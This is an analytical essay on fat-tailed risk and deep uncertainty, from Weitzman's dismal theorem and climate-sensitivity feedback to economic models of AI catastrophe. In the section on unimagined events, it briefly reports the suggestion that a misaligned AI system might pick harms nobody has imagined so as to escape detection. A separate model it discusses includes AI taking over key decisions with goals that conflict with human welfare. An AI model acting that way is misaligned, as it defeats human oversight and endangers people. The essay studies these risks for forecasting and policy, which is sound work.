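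He also argued that a policy maker who gives a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equal credence should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with two equally credible advisers shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to buy fire insurance. Averaging the models does leave a fat tail, just as it left the commuter with most of the wider curve's risk. But if the possible loss is unlimited, the argument works for any credence above zero in the fat-tailed model, so Nordhaus's asteroid example applies again. If the loss is limited, Pindyck's example shows that the thin-tailed model can sometimes recommend more precaution.

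In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) called the dismal theorem "an absurd result" if taken literally, and described it as a theoretical limit whose relevance to policy depends on empirical facts. He listed ways the model could be wrong, including its utility function and its assumption of a power law. He wrote "I do not have a good answer to this important question" about why the probability of catastrophe should follow a power law.

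In 2009 Weitzman described power-law tails as essentially unavoidable once the scale is unknown. A forecaster who accepts the prior s^(−k) still gets that tail, but Weitzman later no longer gave a reason to expect it for climate catastrophe. He still recommended that analysts examine extreme outcomes instead of ignoring them, which requires neither an infinite value nor a power law. Pindyck reaches much the same position without either, arguing that a small but significant probability of catastrophe is enough to justify insurance if the insurance is worth its cost. He adds that society has several catastrophes to insure against. If it would pay 10 per cent of its income to avoid each of twelve, it can't pay for them all, and an infinite value for each would give no way to choose among them.

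### A fat tail from feedback

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, 2007) explains how climate sensitivity can have a long upper tail without an unknown scale or sparse observations. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming adds water vapour to the air and melts reflective ice, which causes further warming. If each degree causes a further g degrees, those cause g² more, and so on, so the total is 1.2 × (1 + g + g² + …), or 1.2/(1−g).

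If uncertainty about g follows a normal curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the central estimate of warming is 1.2/(1 − 0.6), or 3°C. Values of g one standard deviation below and above the mean give 2.3°C and 4.4°C, and values two standard deviations below and above give 1.8°C and 8.6°C. The uncertainty about g is symmetrical, but the uncertainty about warming stretches much further upwards because the denominator, 1 − g, approaches zero as g approaches 1.

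With these numbers, the probability of exceeding 4.5°C is 15 per cent, the same as in Weitzman's comparison of a Pareto and a normal curve. The probability of exceeding 10°C is 1.6 per cent, close to the Pareto's 1.4 per cent and more than ten thousand times the normal curve's. The 1.6 per cent includes a 0.1 per cent chance that g is 1 or more, where the formula does not apply because the warming would never settle.

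Far enough out, this tail is a power law with an exponent of 1. Warming exceeds a large value x only if g lies within 1.2/x of 1, and that interval halves in width each time x doubles. The same exponent appears for any distribution of g that has positive density at 1. But if some physical constraint kept g below 0.9, warming could never exceed 12°C. So this tail, too, depends on a judgement made without observations, in this case about how probable it is that g lies very close to 1. Pindyck similarly points out that feedback models in general can produce fat or thin tails, depending on their parameters.

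The fat tail here seems to have a different source from the one in Weitzman's model, although he thought that all such mechanisms ultimately reflect the difficulty of learning about events outside experience. In his model the tail comes from averaging over an unlimited range of scales, whereas here a thin-tailed uncertainty about g becomes fat-tailed when it passes through a known formula. Any process that amplifies itself, as AI research may come to do, could have a long upper tail for this reason even without such averaging.

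Feedback also explains why Weitzman's figures rose so steeply when he allowed for gases from warming soils. He added 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C but one of 10°C to 22.6°C. However, Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman argue in a 2013 paper that the oceans absorb so much heat that the planet would not reach the temperatures in the far tail for many centuries. They conclude that the tail has little influence on an economic analysis that assumes steady growth and assigns large damages only to very high temperatures.

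### Climate sensitivity as a test

The history of climate sensitivity estimates can help show how much of a long tail came from ignorance of the climate and how much from the choice of prior. Wagner and Zeckhauser report in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that the "likely" range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for over 35 years. Weitzman pooled 22 studies from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Across these studies, the sensitivity that had a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded averaged 7°C, with a median of 6.4°C.

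One of the 22 reported infinity for that value, because its method imposed no meaningful upper limit. Weitzman replaced it with 8.2°C, from a version of the results that the IPCC had cut off at 10°C. Without that cutoff, the average would have been infinite instead of 7°C, so it depends on the decision to truncate one curve and is not a measurement of the climate.

In *On the Generation and Interpretation of Probabilistic Estimates of Climate Sensitivity* (2011), James Annan and Julia Hargreaves traced much of the long tail to a popular prior that treats every sensitivity up to some limit as equally probable. With a limit of 20°C, this prior assigns a 50 per cent chance to a sensitivity above 10°C before any evidence is considered, so it is less neutral than it may look. It corresponds to k = 0 in Weitzman's notation, which is weaker than even the prior Jeffreys used for complete ignorance.

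The effect is easy to reproduce with the feedback formula. Suppose the only evidence is an estimate of g of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The three rows below use this evidence and differ only in the prior.

| Prior | Probability above 6°C | Probability above 10°C | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All values of g equally probable | 6% | 1.6% | 6.4°C |
| All sensitivities up to 10°C equally probable | 20% | 0 | 8.5°C |
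| All sensitivities up to 20°C equally probable | 31% | 14% | 15°C |

A prior can't be neutral about both g and warming, so "let the data decide" doesn't identify a prior. Annan and Hargreaves found that with priors they considered reasonable, the 95th percentile was close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C. Their objection applies directly to the studies Weitzman pooled, and it weakens the figures he used to show that his theorem matters in practice. It applies less to the theorem itself, whose prior already favours small scales over large ones.

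Later assessments narrowed the range. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Steven Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) gave a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. Under alternative assumptions, the 95th percentile went as high as 5.7°C. The IPCC's sixth assessment (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

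Much of the narrowing came from how Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence. They used the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past, and judged these to be largely independent. A high sensitivity that fits one line of evidence is still improbable if it conflicts with another. Nordhaus had criticised Weitzman for pooling studies without combining their evidence in this way. He gave the example of averaging two upper bounds, one from 10 observations and one from 10,000, which produces a figure more than fifteen times as high as the bound from all the observations together. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, had himself granted that the 22 studies needed a more careful method, possibly one that multiplied probabilities.

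In the feedback example, combining two independent estimates of g, each with a standard deviation of 0.13, gives one with a standard deviation of 0.092 and cuts the probability of exceeding 10°C from 1.6 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. Fitting the formula to the 95th percentile that Sherwood and colleagues found, while keeping the centre at 3°C, requires a standard deviation of 0.088 and gives a probability of about 0.07 per cent.

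The tail exponent in this example is 1 both before and after the extra evidence, so the evidence made extreme warming far less probable without making the tail thin in Weitzman's sense. Percentiles such as those in the newer assessments can't show whether the real tail is thin, but they do give a better bound on how much probability lies beyond 5 or 6°C. For most decisions, that bound matters more than the exponent. It covers only the faster feedbacks, however. Weitzman's estimates for extreme warming also included carbon from thawing soils and sea beds, and a narrower range for the standard sensitivity doesn't make that addition any less uncertain.

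The bound is also disputed. James Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Global Warming in the Pipeline*, inferred a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, from the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods. Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum Pattern Effects Reduce Climate Sensitivity Estimates*, also studied the last ice age, but accounted for how its ice sheets changed the pattern of ocean temperatures. After combining the result with other evidence, they estimated 2.9°C, with a 95th percentile of 4.1°C, which is below Hansen's central estimate. The two groups disagree about how to interpret the same cold period, and a different prior for the far tail would not resolve that disagreement.

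## Unknown parameters, wrong models and outcomes nobody has listed

The two groups that studied the last ice age disagree about how to model it, and Weitzman's theorem doesn't cover that kind of disagreement. Of the three things that people call structural uncertainty, it covers only uncertainty about a model's parameters. For example, the commuter may not know the standard deviation of the delays. She may also be wrong that delays follow a normal curve. And the company may close the route, which her model doesn't include because it isn't a delay of any length.

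Weitzman considers the case where the standard deviation is unknown. The analyst then averages over possible standard deviations with no upper limit, and the weight she gives them falls slowly as they get larger, which fattens the tail. Wrong models and unlisted outcomes work differently.

### When the argument may be unsound

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster takes for granted that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is really the probability of the disaster given that the argument is watertight. The underlying theory could be flawed, the model could misrepresent the problem, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If A is the claim that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, the overall probability is

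P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the calculation puts the probability of disaster at one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument behind it is unsound. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes 0.99 in a million to the total probability. The possibility that it is unsound contributes 1 per cent of the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which the calculation doesn't provide.

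| Probability of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 in a million |

In the row for 1 in 100, the original calculation accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. Making that calculation more precise would be wasted effort, and having a second team check the argument would be more useful.

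A forum post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. Website staff mix up the candidates more often than once in a billion times, so readers shouldn't be that confident in the published figure. The post also considers the objection that a faulty model is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. For tiny probabilities, these errors mostly don't cancel, because the true probability can be much further above the estimate than below it. Suppose an argument puts a probability at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the true probability is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Those two average about one in 2,000, so the overall probability rises to about 6 in a million.

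Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities of less than 10^(−40). Suppose the argument behind such a figure had a one in a billion chance of being unsound, and that if it were unsound, the probability of disaster would be one in a billion. The overall probability would be about 10^(−18), which is 10^22 times as high as 10^(−40). Both inputs are invented, so 10^(−18) is not an estimate of the danger, but it's hard to see how anyone could be confident enough in an argument to justify 10^(−40).

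AI is different because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes. If an argument puts the probability of disaster at 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, the overall probability is between 9.9 and 10.9 per cent. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being unsound, the range is 5 to 55 per cent. Doubt about the argument can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it. Anyone using the formula to argue for a higher figure has to explain why disaster would be more likely than 10 per cent if the argument were unsound.

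The formula covers a single event, so a forecaster who wants a tail has to apply it to every size of loss. The probability of a loss greater than x is then 99 per cent of the trusted model's figure plus 1 per cent of the alternative's. For large enough x, most of that probability comes from the model with the fatter tail.

Suppose the trusted model is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the alternative is a wider normal curve, the tail stays thin, as it did when the commuter considered only two standard deviations. If it is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, the forecast's probability of exceeding 100 is 1 in 10,000 and its mean is infinite. So doubt about a model fattens the tail if one of the alternatives has a fat tail, or if the alternatives' scales have no upper limit. Someone who suspects that the model is wrong but has no idea what would replace it can't tell what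 shape the tail should have.

### Errors about errors

The 1 per cent chance of a flaw is itself an estimate. For a single event, uncertainty about that estimate doesn't change the total probability of disaster, as long as the probability of disaster if there is a flaw stays fixed. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent gets the same total as one who is sure it is 1 per cent. But uncertainty does matter when the uncertain quantity is a scale parameter, such as a standard deviation, as Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo show in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*.

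The calculation starts with a normal curve and an estimate of its standard deviation. The true standard deviation is equally likely to be higher or lower than the estimate by some fraction ε, so the forecast averages two normal curves. The error rate is uncertain too, so a second layer multiplies each standard deviation by 1+ε or 1−ε again, which gives four curves, and so on. After n layers with the same ε, the variance is (1+ε²)^n times the original.

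With errors of 10 per cent and 25 layers, the variance is only 1.28 times the original, but the probability of an outcome more than 10 of the original standard deviations above the mean rises from about 1 in 10^23 to about 1 in 36,000. The paper reports this result for errors of 1 per cent, but recalculation shows that the captions of its two tables are swapped. With errors of 1 per cent, the probability is about 3,300 times the original but still below 1 in 10^19.

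Even with errors of 10 per cent, the tail is thin in Weitzman's sense. The widest curve in the average has a standard deviation of about 10.8, and far enough out, the forecast's tail falls as fast as that curve's. The probability of exceeding 100 is about 4 in 10^28. Taleb and Cirillo call such tails fat because they use the word for any tail thicker than a normal curve's.

As more layers are added, the variance grows without limit, however small the error rate. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the typical standard deviation shrinks slightly as layers accumulate. Raising a standard deviation by 10 per cent and then lowering it by 10 per cent, for example, leaves it at 99 per cent of its original value. After very many layers, the result is a distribution no forecaster would want to use, with nearly all the probability close to the mean and a vanishing share extremely far away.

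If the errors shrink from one layer to the next, even an infinite number of layers has a limited effect. Taleb and Cirillo give an example where the first error is 20 per cent and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before. The variance is then 1.23 times as large. The fourth moment, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean and weights extreme outcomes heavily, is a little over three times as large. The standard deviation can never exceed 6.7 times the original estimate, so the tail is thin, as it was when the commuter could set an upper limit on the scale.

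Getting a power law requires a further step. If the errors are numerous, small and independent, the logarithm of the precision (1/s²) is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normal and the precision is roughly lognormal. Averaging normal curves over a lognormal precision has no closed formula, so Taleb and Cirillo replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, which gives a Student-t distribution with power-law tails.

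They defend substituting a gamma distribution for the lognormal as cautious because the lognormal has the heavier right tail, but the right tail of the precision corresponds to very small standard deviations. Extreme outcomes come from precision close to zero, where the gamma distribution has much more probability. If the original standard deviation is 1 and the errors are large enough to give the Student-t 3 degrees of freedom, the probability of an outcome above 100 is about 1 in 1.3 million with the gamma distribution and less than 1 in 10^22 with the lognormal. The lognormal version still has a fat tail by Weitzman's criterion, but the power law comes from using the gamma distribution instead.

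Uncertainty about the scale of an estimate's error gives a fat tail if the probability of very large scales falls more slowly than a normal curve does, and a thin tail if the scale has an upper limit. The fact that every estimate has an error, and that the error has its own error, doesn't establish which case applies.

### Events nobody has imagined

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts also can't list all the harmful events that frontier AI could cause. With a new drug, analysts usually know what can go wrong and need to find out how often it does. The paper sorts events into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined, and those that God alone knows.

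It models losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate λ. Each causes a loss drawn from a severity distribution with mean ξ, so the expected loss per year is λξ. A type of event that happens once in 500 years on average and costs 50 billion dollars each time adds 100 million dollars to the expected loss per year.

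We can't calculate λ or ξ for events that have never happened, because there are no records of them. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The first group would then add the results to the estimates for observed events, publish the total and write another scenario.

The proposal builds on an exercise in which the US terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, counting property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI scenario in which a terrorist attacks the New York subway with a nerve agent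 made with an AI model's help.

The Atlanta exercise deals with the cost of the attack but not its probability, so it provides no evidence that underwriters can estimate λ. Estimating λ may well be harder than estimating the cost, where it helps that insurers know which buildings they cover. A bomb on that corner at that hour has practically no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the rate of attacks broadly like it, and that rate depends on how broadly they define the class.

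Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss by (1−π)λξ for each imagined type of event, where π is the probability that she would have thought of it anyway. If π is 0.2 in the example above, her estimate is 80 million dollars a year too low. But this result measures her error against the speculators' estimate. If the underwriters exaggerate, she may be closer to the truth. The paper discusses this possibility and relies on separating the two groups to keep frightening stories from inflating the estimates, but it has no data on whether that works.

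Unlisted events fatten the tail of a forecast only if the forecaster reserves some probability for them and decides how large their losses might be. If she doesn't, and every listed loss has an upper limit, her forecast gives no probability to losses above the highest limit. Suppose no listed loss can exceed a trillion dollars and she reserves a 1 in 1,000 chance each year for unlisted events. The shape of her tail beyond a trillion dollars then depends entirely on how large she assumes the unlisted losses might be.

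*Dark Speculation* doesn't take that step. It treats the unimagined events as outside the model and leaves them out of its estimate. It also assumes that losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which rules out fat tails in Weitzman's sense, although the paper says its framework can accommodate massive extremes. This assumption is stronger than the main results require, because the formulas for the expected loss and its variance need only a finite mean and variance, which many power laws have.

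The bus example suggests that a forecaster can estimate a tail without naming the events in it. The commuter can forecast long delays without listing floods, strikes and burst tyres, because they all cause delays measured in minutes and the delays she has seen came from the same mix of causes. Carpenter and colleagues' claim that specifying a loss distribution requires knowing something about what could go wrong therefore seems too strict. The data cover an unnamed event if its harm can be measured on the same scale and the process that produced the data could also produce the event. Losses caused by older software may be little help in estimating the harms of an AI system that can do things no earlier software could. A forecaster can still assign a tail to those harms, but the loss data don't support it.

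Writing more scenarios would add some events to the list, but it's hard to tell how many would remain unlisted. If the writers stop producing new ideas, it may be because few are left or because they keep imagining variations on what they already know. Carpenter and colleagues also mention that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, might favour harms that people haven't imagined, because nobody is prepared to detect them. In that case, unlisted events could become more likely as the list got longer.

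### Reporting ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance explicitly instead of hiding it inside a single probability. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, the share of sides not known to be blank. Lohn puts the probability at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, and it closes once all six sides are visible.

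For AI risk, Lohn represents an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C+N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 therefore gives a probability of 25 per cent, and so does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. Their probabilities match even though the first expert thinks she knows all that matters, while the second knows almost nothing and can't rule out catastrophe. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

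The second expert's 25 per cent is fragile, though, because the formula C/(C+N) assumes that the missing evidence will divide in the same proportions as the available evidence. That is a bold assumption when only 0.4 per cent of the evidence is available. Splitting the missing evidence equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 49.9 per cent. For the die, it would give 5/12 instead of 1/3.

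Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what they mean by the other 85 and 80 per cent, and on how the analyst treats conflict between the two experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

| What the other 85 and 80 per cent mean | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
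| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging. He acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at stating belief than at stating probability. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

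The answers don't determine what to do. Suppose someone would lose 60 dollars if the die landed on a star. Multiplying this loss by her belief in a star gives 10 dollars, by the probability 20, and by the plausibility 40. If she can insure against the loss for 30 dollars, she has to decide which figure to act on.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, say that climate change involves deep uncertainty, or ambiguity, which people can't readily express in probabilities, and they see this as a problem for expected utility theory. Many people will pay extra to avoid unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. But in Weitzman's model, ignorance matters even to someone who simply maximises expected utility. In the earlier example with three observations and a floor of 0.1 per cent, not knowing the scale raised the value of a guaranteed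 future unit from 1.02 to 5.5. A forecaster who averages over what she doesn't know has already accounted for her ignorance, so adding a separate dislike of ambiguity might count it twice.

This works for an unknown scale, because averaging gives extreme outcomes more probability, but it doesn't work for the die. Someone who maximises expected utility and puts the probability of a star at 1/3 will pay the same for insurance as she would for a die known to have exactly two stars. If someone would pay more because she hasn't seen three of the sides, expected utility can't explain why. So Weitzman's approach accounts for only some of what looks like ambiguity aversion.

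A single probability is hard to avoid when a decision can't wait. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that there is no alternative to rough expert probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Lohn's numbers are more useful to someone who can pay for research first. New evidence would hardly change the estimate of the expert who reports no ignorance, but it could shift the estimate of the expert with I = 0.996 to almost any value. A good study could therefore be worth far more to a government that relies on the second expert.

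Plausibility alone is a poor guide to action on extreme harms. If an expert's ignorance is 0.996, any loss that the evidence doesn't exclude has a plausibility of at least 99.6 per cent, whether it is a billion dollars or human extinction. Lohn expects such "alarmingly large" numbers may lead to more aggressive policy on AI. But any other danger that nobody has studied would get the same number, so a government couldn't use plausibility to choose which of these dangers to act on.

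## An uncertain probability and an uncertain size of loss

Most estimates of AI catastrophe give the probability of a single yes-or-no event, such as human extinction by 2100. Two experts may both answer 5 per cent, though one is sure of that figure and the other thinks the true chance could be almost anything between zero and 50 per cent. The second expert has no more reason to worry than the first, because the chances that expert considers possible still average to 5 per cent. In the bus example, by contrast, the commuter's doubt about the standard deviation made long delays more likely.

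Let θ be the unknown probability of the event and f(θ) the density that describes an expert's beliefs about it. Then

P(event) = ∫ P(event | θ) f(θ) dθ
= ∫ θ f(θ) dθ, which is the mean of θ.

Only the mean of f affects the probability of the event. An expert who thinks θ is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent should give the event a 5 per cent chance, and so should one who is 95 per cent sure that it's impossible and 5 per cent sure that it's inevitable. If the size of the loss is fixed, both should calculate the same expected loss as someone who is certain that θ is 5 per cent.

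The commuter's doubt about the standard deviation affected her estimate of the probability of a long delay because that probability isn't proportional to the standard deviation. After three mornings, her average standard deviation across the two candidates was about 2.3 minutes. If she had been sure of that value, she would have expected a bus more than ten minutes late about once in 110,000 mornings, but averaging the probabilities from both candidates gave once in 150.

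### When the spread still matters

Suppose the 5 per cent applies to each of twenty periods. If θ is known to be 5 per cent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If θ is equally likely to be zero in every period or 10 per cent in every period, the chance is 56 per cent, because half the time there is no danger. Uncertainty about θ therefore makes catastrophe less likely in this case. Uncertainty makes catastrophe more likely if it requires two safeguards to fail and both have the same unknown failure rate. If that rate is known to be 5 per cent, the probability that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If it is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent, the probability is 0.5 per cent.

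Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps have the same problem. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as p1p2p3 + p1p2(1−p3)p4. Here p1 is the probability that AI able to do all human work arrives, p2 that it takes over the main decisions, p3 that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p4 that, if its goals don't conflict at the start, nobody can correct them later.

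Suppose such AI is certain to arrive, and consider only the first term. If p2 and p3 each average 50 per cent, multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. But perhaps both depend on how hard AI is to control, so that they are either both 10 per cent or both 90 per cent, with equal probability. Their product then averages 41 per cent. Multiplying best guesses for each step is safe only if the uncertainties about the steps are unrelated.

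The spread of an expert's beliefs about θ, the chance of a catastrophe in each period, also determines how much the expert can learn from periods without one. An expert who is certain that θ is 5 per cent will still hold that estimate after twenty such periods. An expert who thinks θ is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent also starts with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, but after the same twenty periods should lower the chance for the next period to 1.1 per cent.

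Uncertainty about θ also affects what is worth studying. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and preventing it would cost 8. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 5, so prevention isn't worth buying, whether or not the 5 per cent is firm. But if θ is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent, a study that finds out which would save 2 when it is 10 per cent, because spending 8 would then avoid an expected loss of 10. The study is therefore worth up to 1 in advance, whereas it would be worth nothing if the 5 per cent were firm.

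### Twenty periods without a catastrophe

Scarce data make the probability of a single event hard to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe has the same unknown chance θ in every period, and none has occurred in 20 periods. A standard prior for θ is the Beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act as the numbers of catastrophes and quiet periods the forecaster has already seen. After n more quiet periods, the chance of a catastrophe in the next one is a/(a+b+n).

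The table compares a uniform prior (a = b = 1), Jeffreys' prior for an unknown probability (a = b = 0.5), and a more optimistic prior with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

| Prior | Chance per period before any data | Next period, after 20 quiet ones | At least one in the next 20 | Next period, if one of the 20 had a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 50% | 1/22 = 4.5% | 49% | 9.1% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.5/21 = 2.4% | 29% | 7.1% |
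| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.1/21 = 0.48% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The highest estimate for the next period is more than nine times the lowest, and further quiet periods don't bring them closer in relative terms. After 100 quiet periods, the estimates are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.10 per cent, so the highest is still about ten times the lowest. If there had been a single catastrophe in the 20 periods, the highest would be less than twice the lowest. A clean record therefore shows that the chance per period is probably low, but not whether it is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

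This sensitivity to the prior resembles the problem with Weitzman's tail, but here the outcome is yes or no and θ can't exceed 1, so neither has a fat tail. Only the waiting time until a catastrophe has no upper limit. With the uniform prior, the chance of at least m more quiet periods is 21/(21+m), a power law with an exponent of 1, so the expected wait is infinite. The extreme outcomes in this tail are very long stretches without a catastrophe, so its fatness is no reason for alarm.

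### Harms with an upper limit

Applying Weitzman's argument to AI requires a distribution of severity, the size of the harm. If severity is measured in deaths, it cannot exceed the world's population of about 8 billion, so the distribution is thin-tailed by definition. But a power law cut off at 8 billion behaves like an ordinary power law over most of its range, and the most severe outcomes can still account for most of the expected loss.

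For example, suppose the death toll of events that kill at least 1,000 people follows a power law that stops at 8 billion.

| Tail exponent | Mean deaths per event | Chance of more than 800 million deaths | Share of expected deaths from such events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 1,300 | 68% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 1 in 890,000 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 1 in 740 million | 0.08% |

With an exponent of 0.5, the median event kills about 4,000 people, but the mean is about 700 times as high. Someone who had seen a few dozen such events would probably not have seen any of the very large ones that account for most of the expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.5, ignoring those very large events would hardly change the mean. Because the harm is bounded, all three distributions are thin-tailed in Weitzman's sense, so his distinction between thin and fat tails doesn't help with the decision.

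A smooth curve may also be wrong near the limit, because something that kills most people might well kill everyone. If one in 1,000 of these events caused extinction, that alone would add 8 million expected deaths per event, nearly three times the highest mean in the table.

The limit depends on what counts as a loss. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, cites an estimate that future people might outnumber everyone who has lived so far by a billion billion to one. Counting those lives would greatly raise the limit. With an exponent of 0.5, the expected loss grows with the square root of the limit, so a limit 100 times as high makes the expected loss ten times as large.

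Losses of consumption are also bounded, since nobody can lose more than 100 per cent, but Weitzman's model uses the logarithm of consumption, which has no lower bound. If consumption falls to 1 per cent of its present level, the logarithm falls by 4.6, and if it falls to 0.01 per cent, by 9.2. The second loss is less than one percentage point larger than the first but twice as large in logarithms. Weitzman's argument depends on this variable having no lower bound, on its scale being unknown, and on people staying alive while their consumption approaches zero. Whether AI harms have an unknown scale is a separate question.

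### How economists have modelled the danger

The best-known economic models of AI catastrophe represent the danger mostly as a probability of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. He sets the utility of death at zero and values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. The ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption rises as people get richer, and society should stop running the AI once that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

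With an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 6 to 10. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, further consumption adds much less to utility, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never start. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up".

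Doubt about which of his figures is right affects the result mainly by changing the average risk. With log utility, a planner who thinks 1 and 2 per cent equally likely should run the AI for about 7.5 years, compared with 6.7 years if she were sure of 1.5 per cent. This small difference comes from repeated exposure. The result depends far more on the average risk and the shape of the utility function than on the doubt itself.

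Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway. His model has a single extinction risk, 1 per cent in the baseline, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a life valued at 10 million dollars and no weight on future generations, he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

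That figure is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. After discounting, he values a remaining life at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The formula seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend would be zero at a 1 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent of GDP at a 10 per cent risk. His broader case for large spending can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is higher than 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of two survey medians he mentions, the corrected formula gives 8.3 per cent of GDP.

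Jones also runs 10 million simulations with varying parameters, drawing the risk evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent, and reports that optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. Each simulation finds the best amount for someone who knows that simulation's parameters, and in a third of them the best amount is zero. A government that doesn't know the parameters has to choose one amount. Since its expected utility depends on the average risk, an even spread from 0 to 2 per cent should lead to the same choice as a known risk of 1 per cent. The simulations therefore show how the best amount varies with the parameters, but their 8.1 per cent average isn't advice for a government that is unsure of those parameters.

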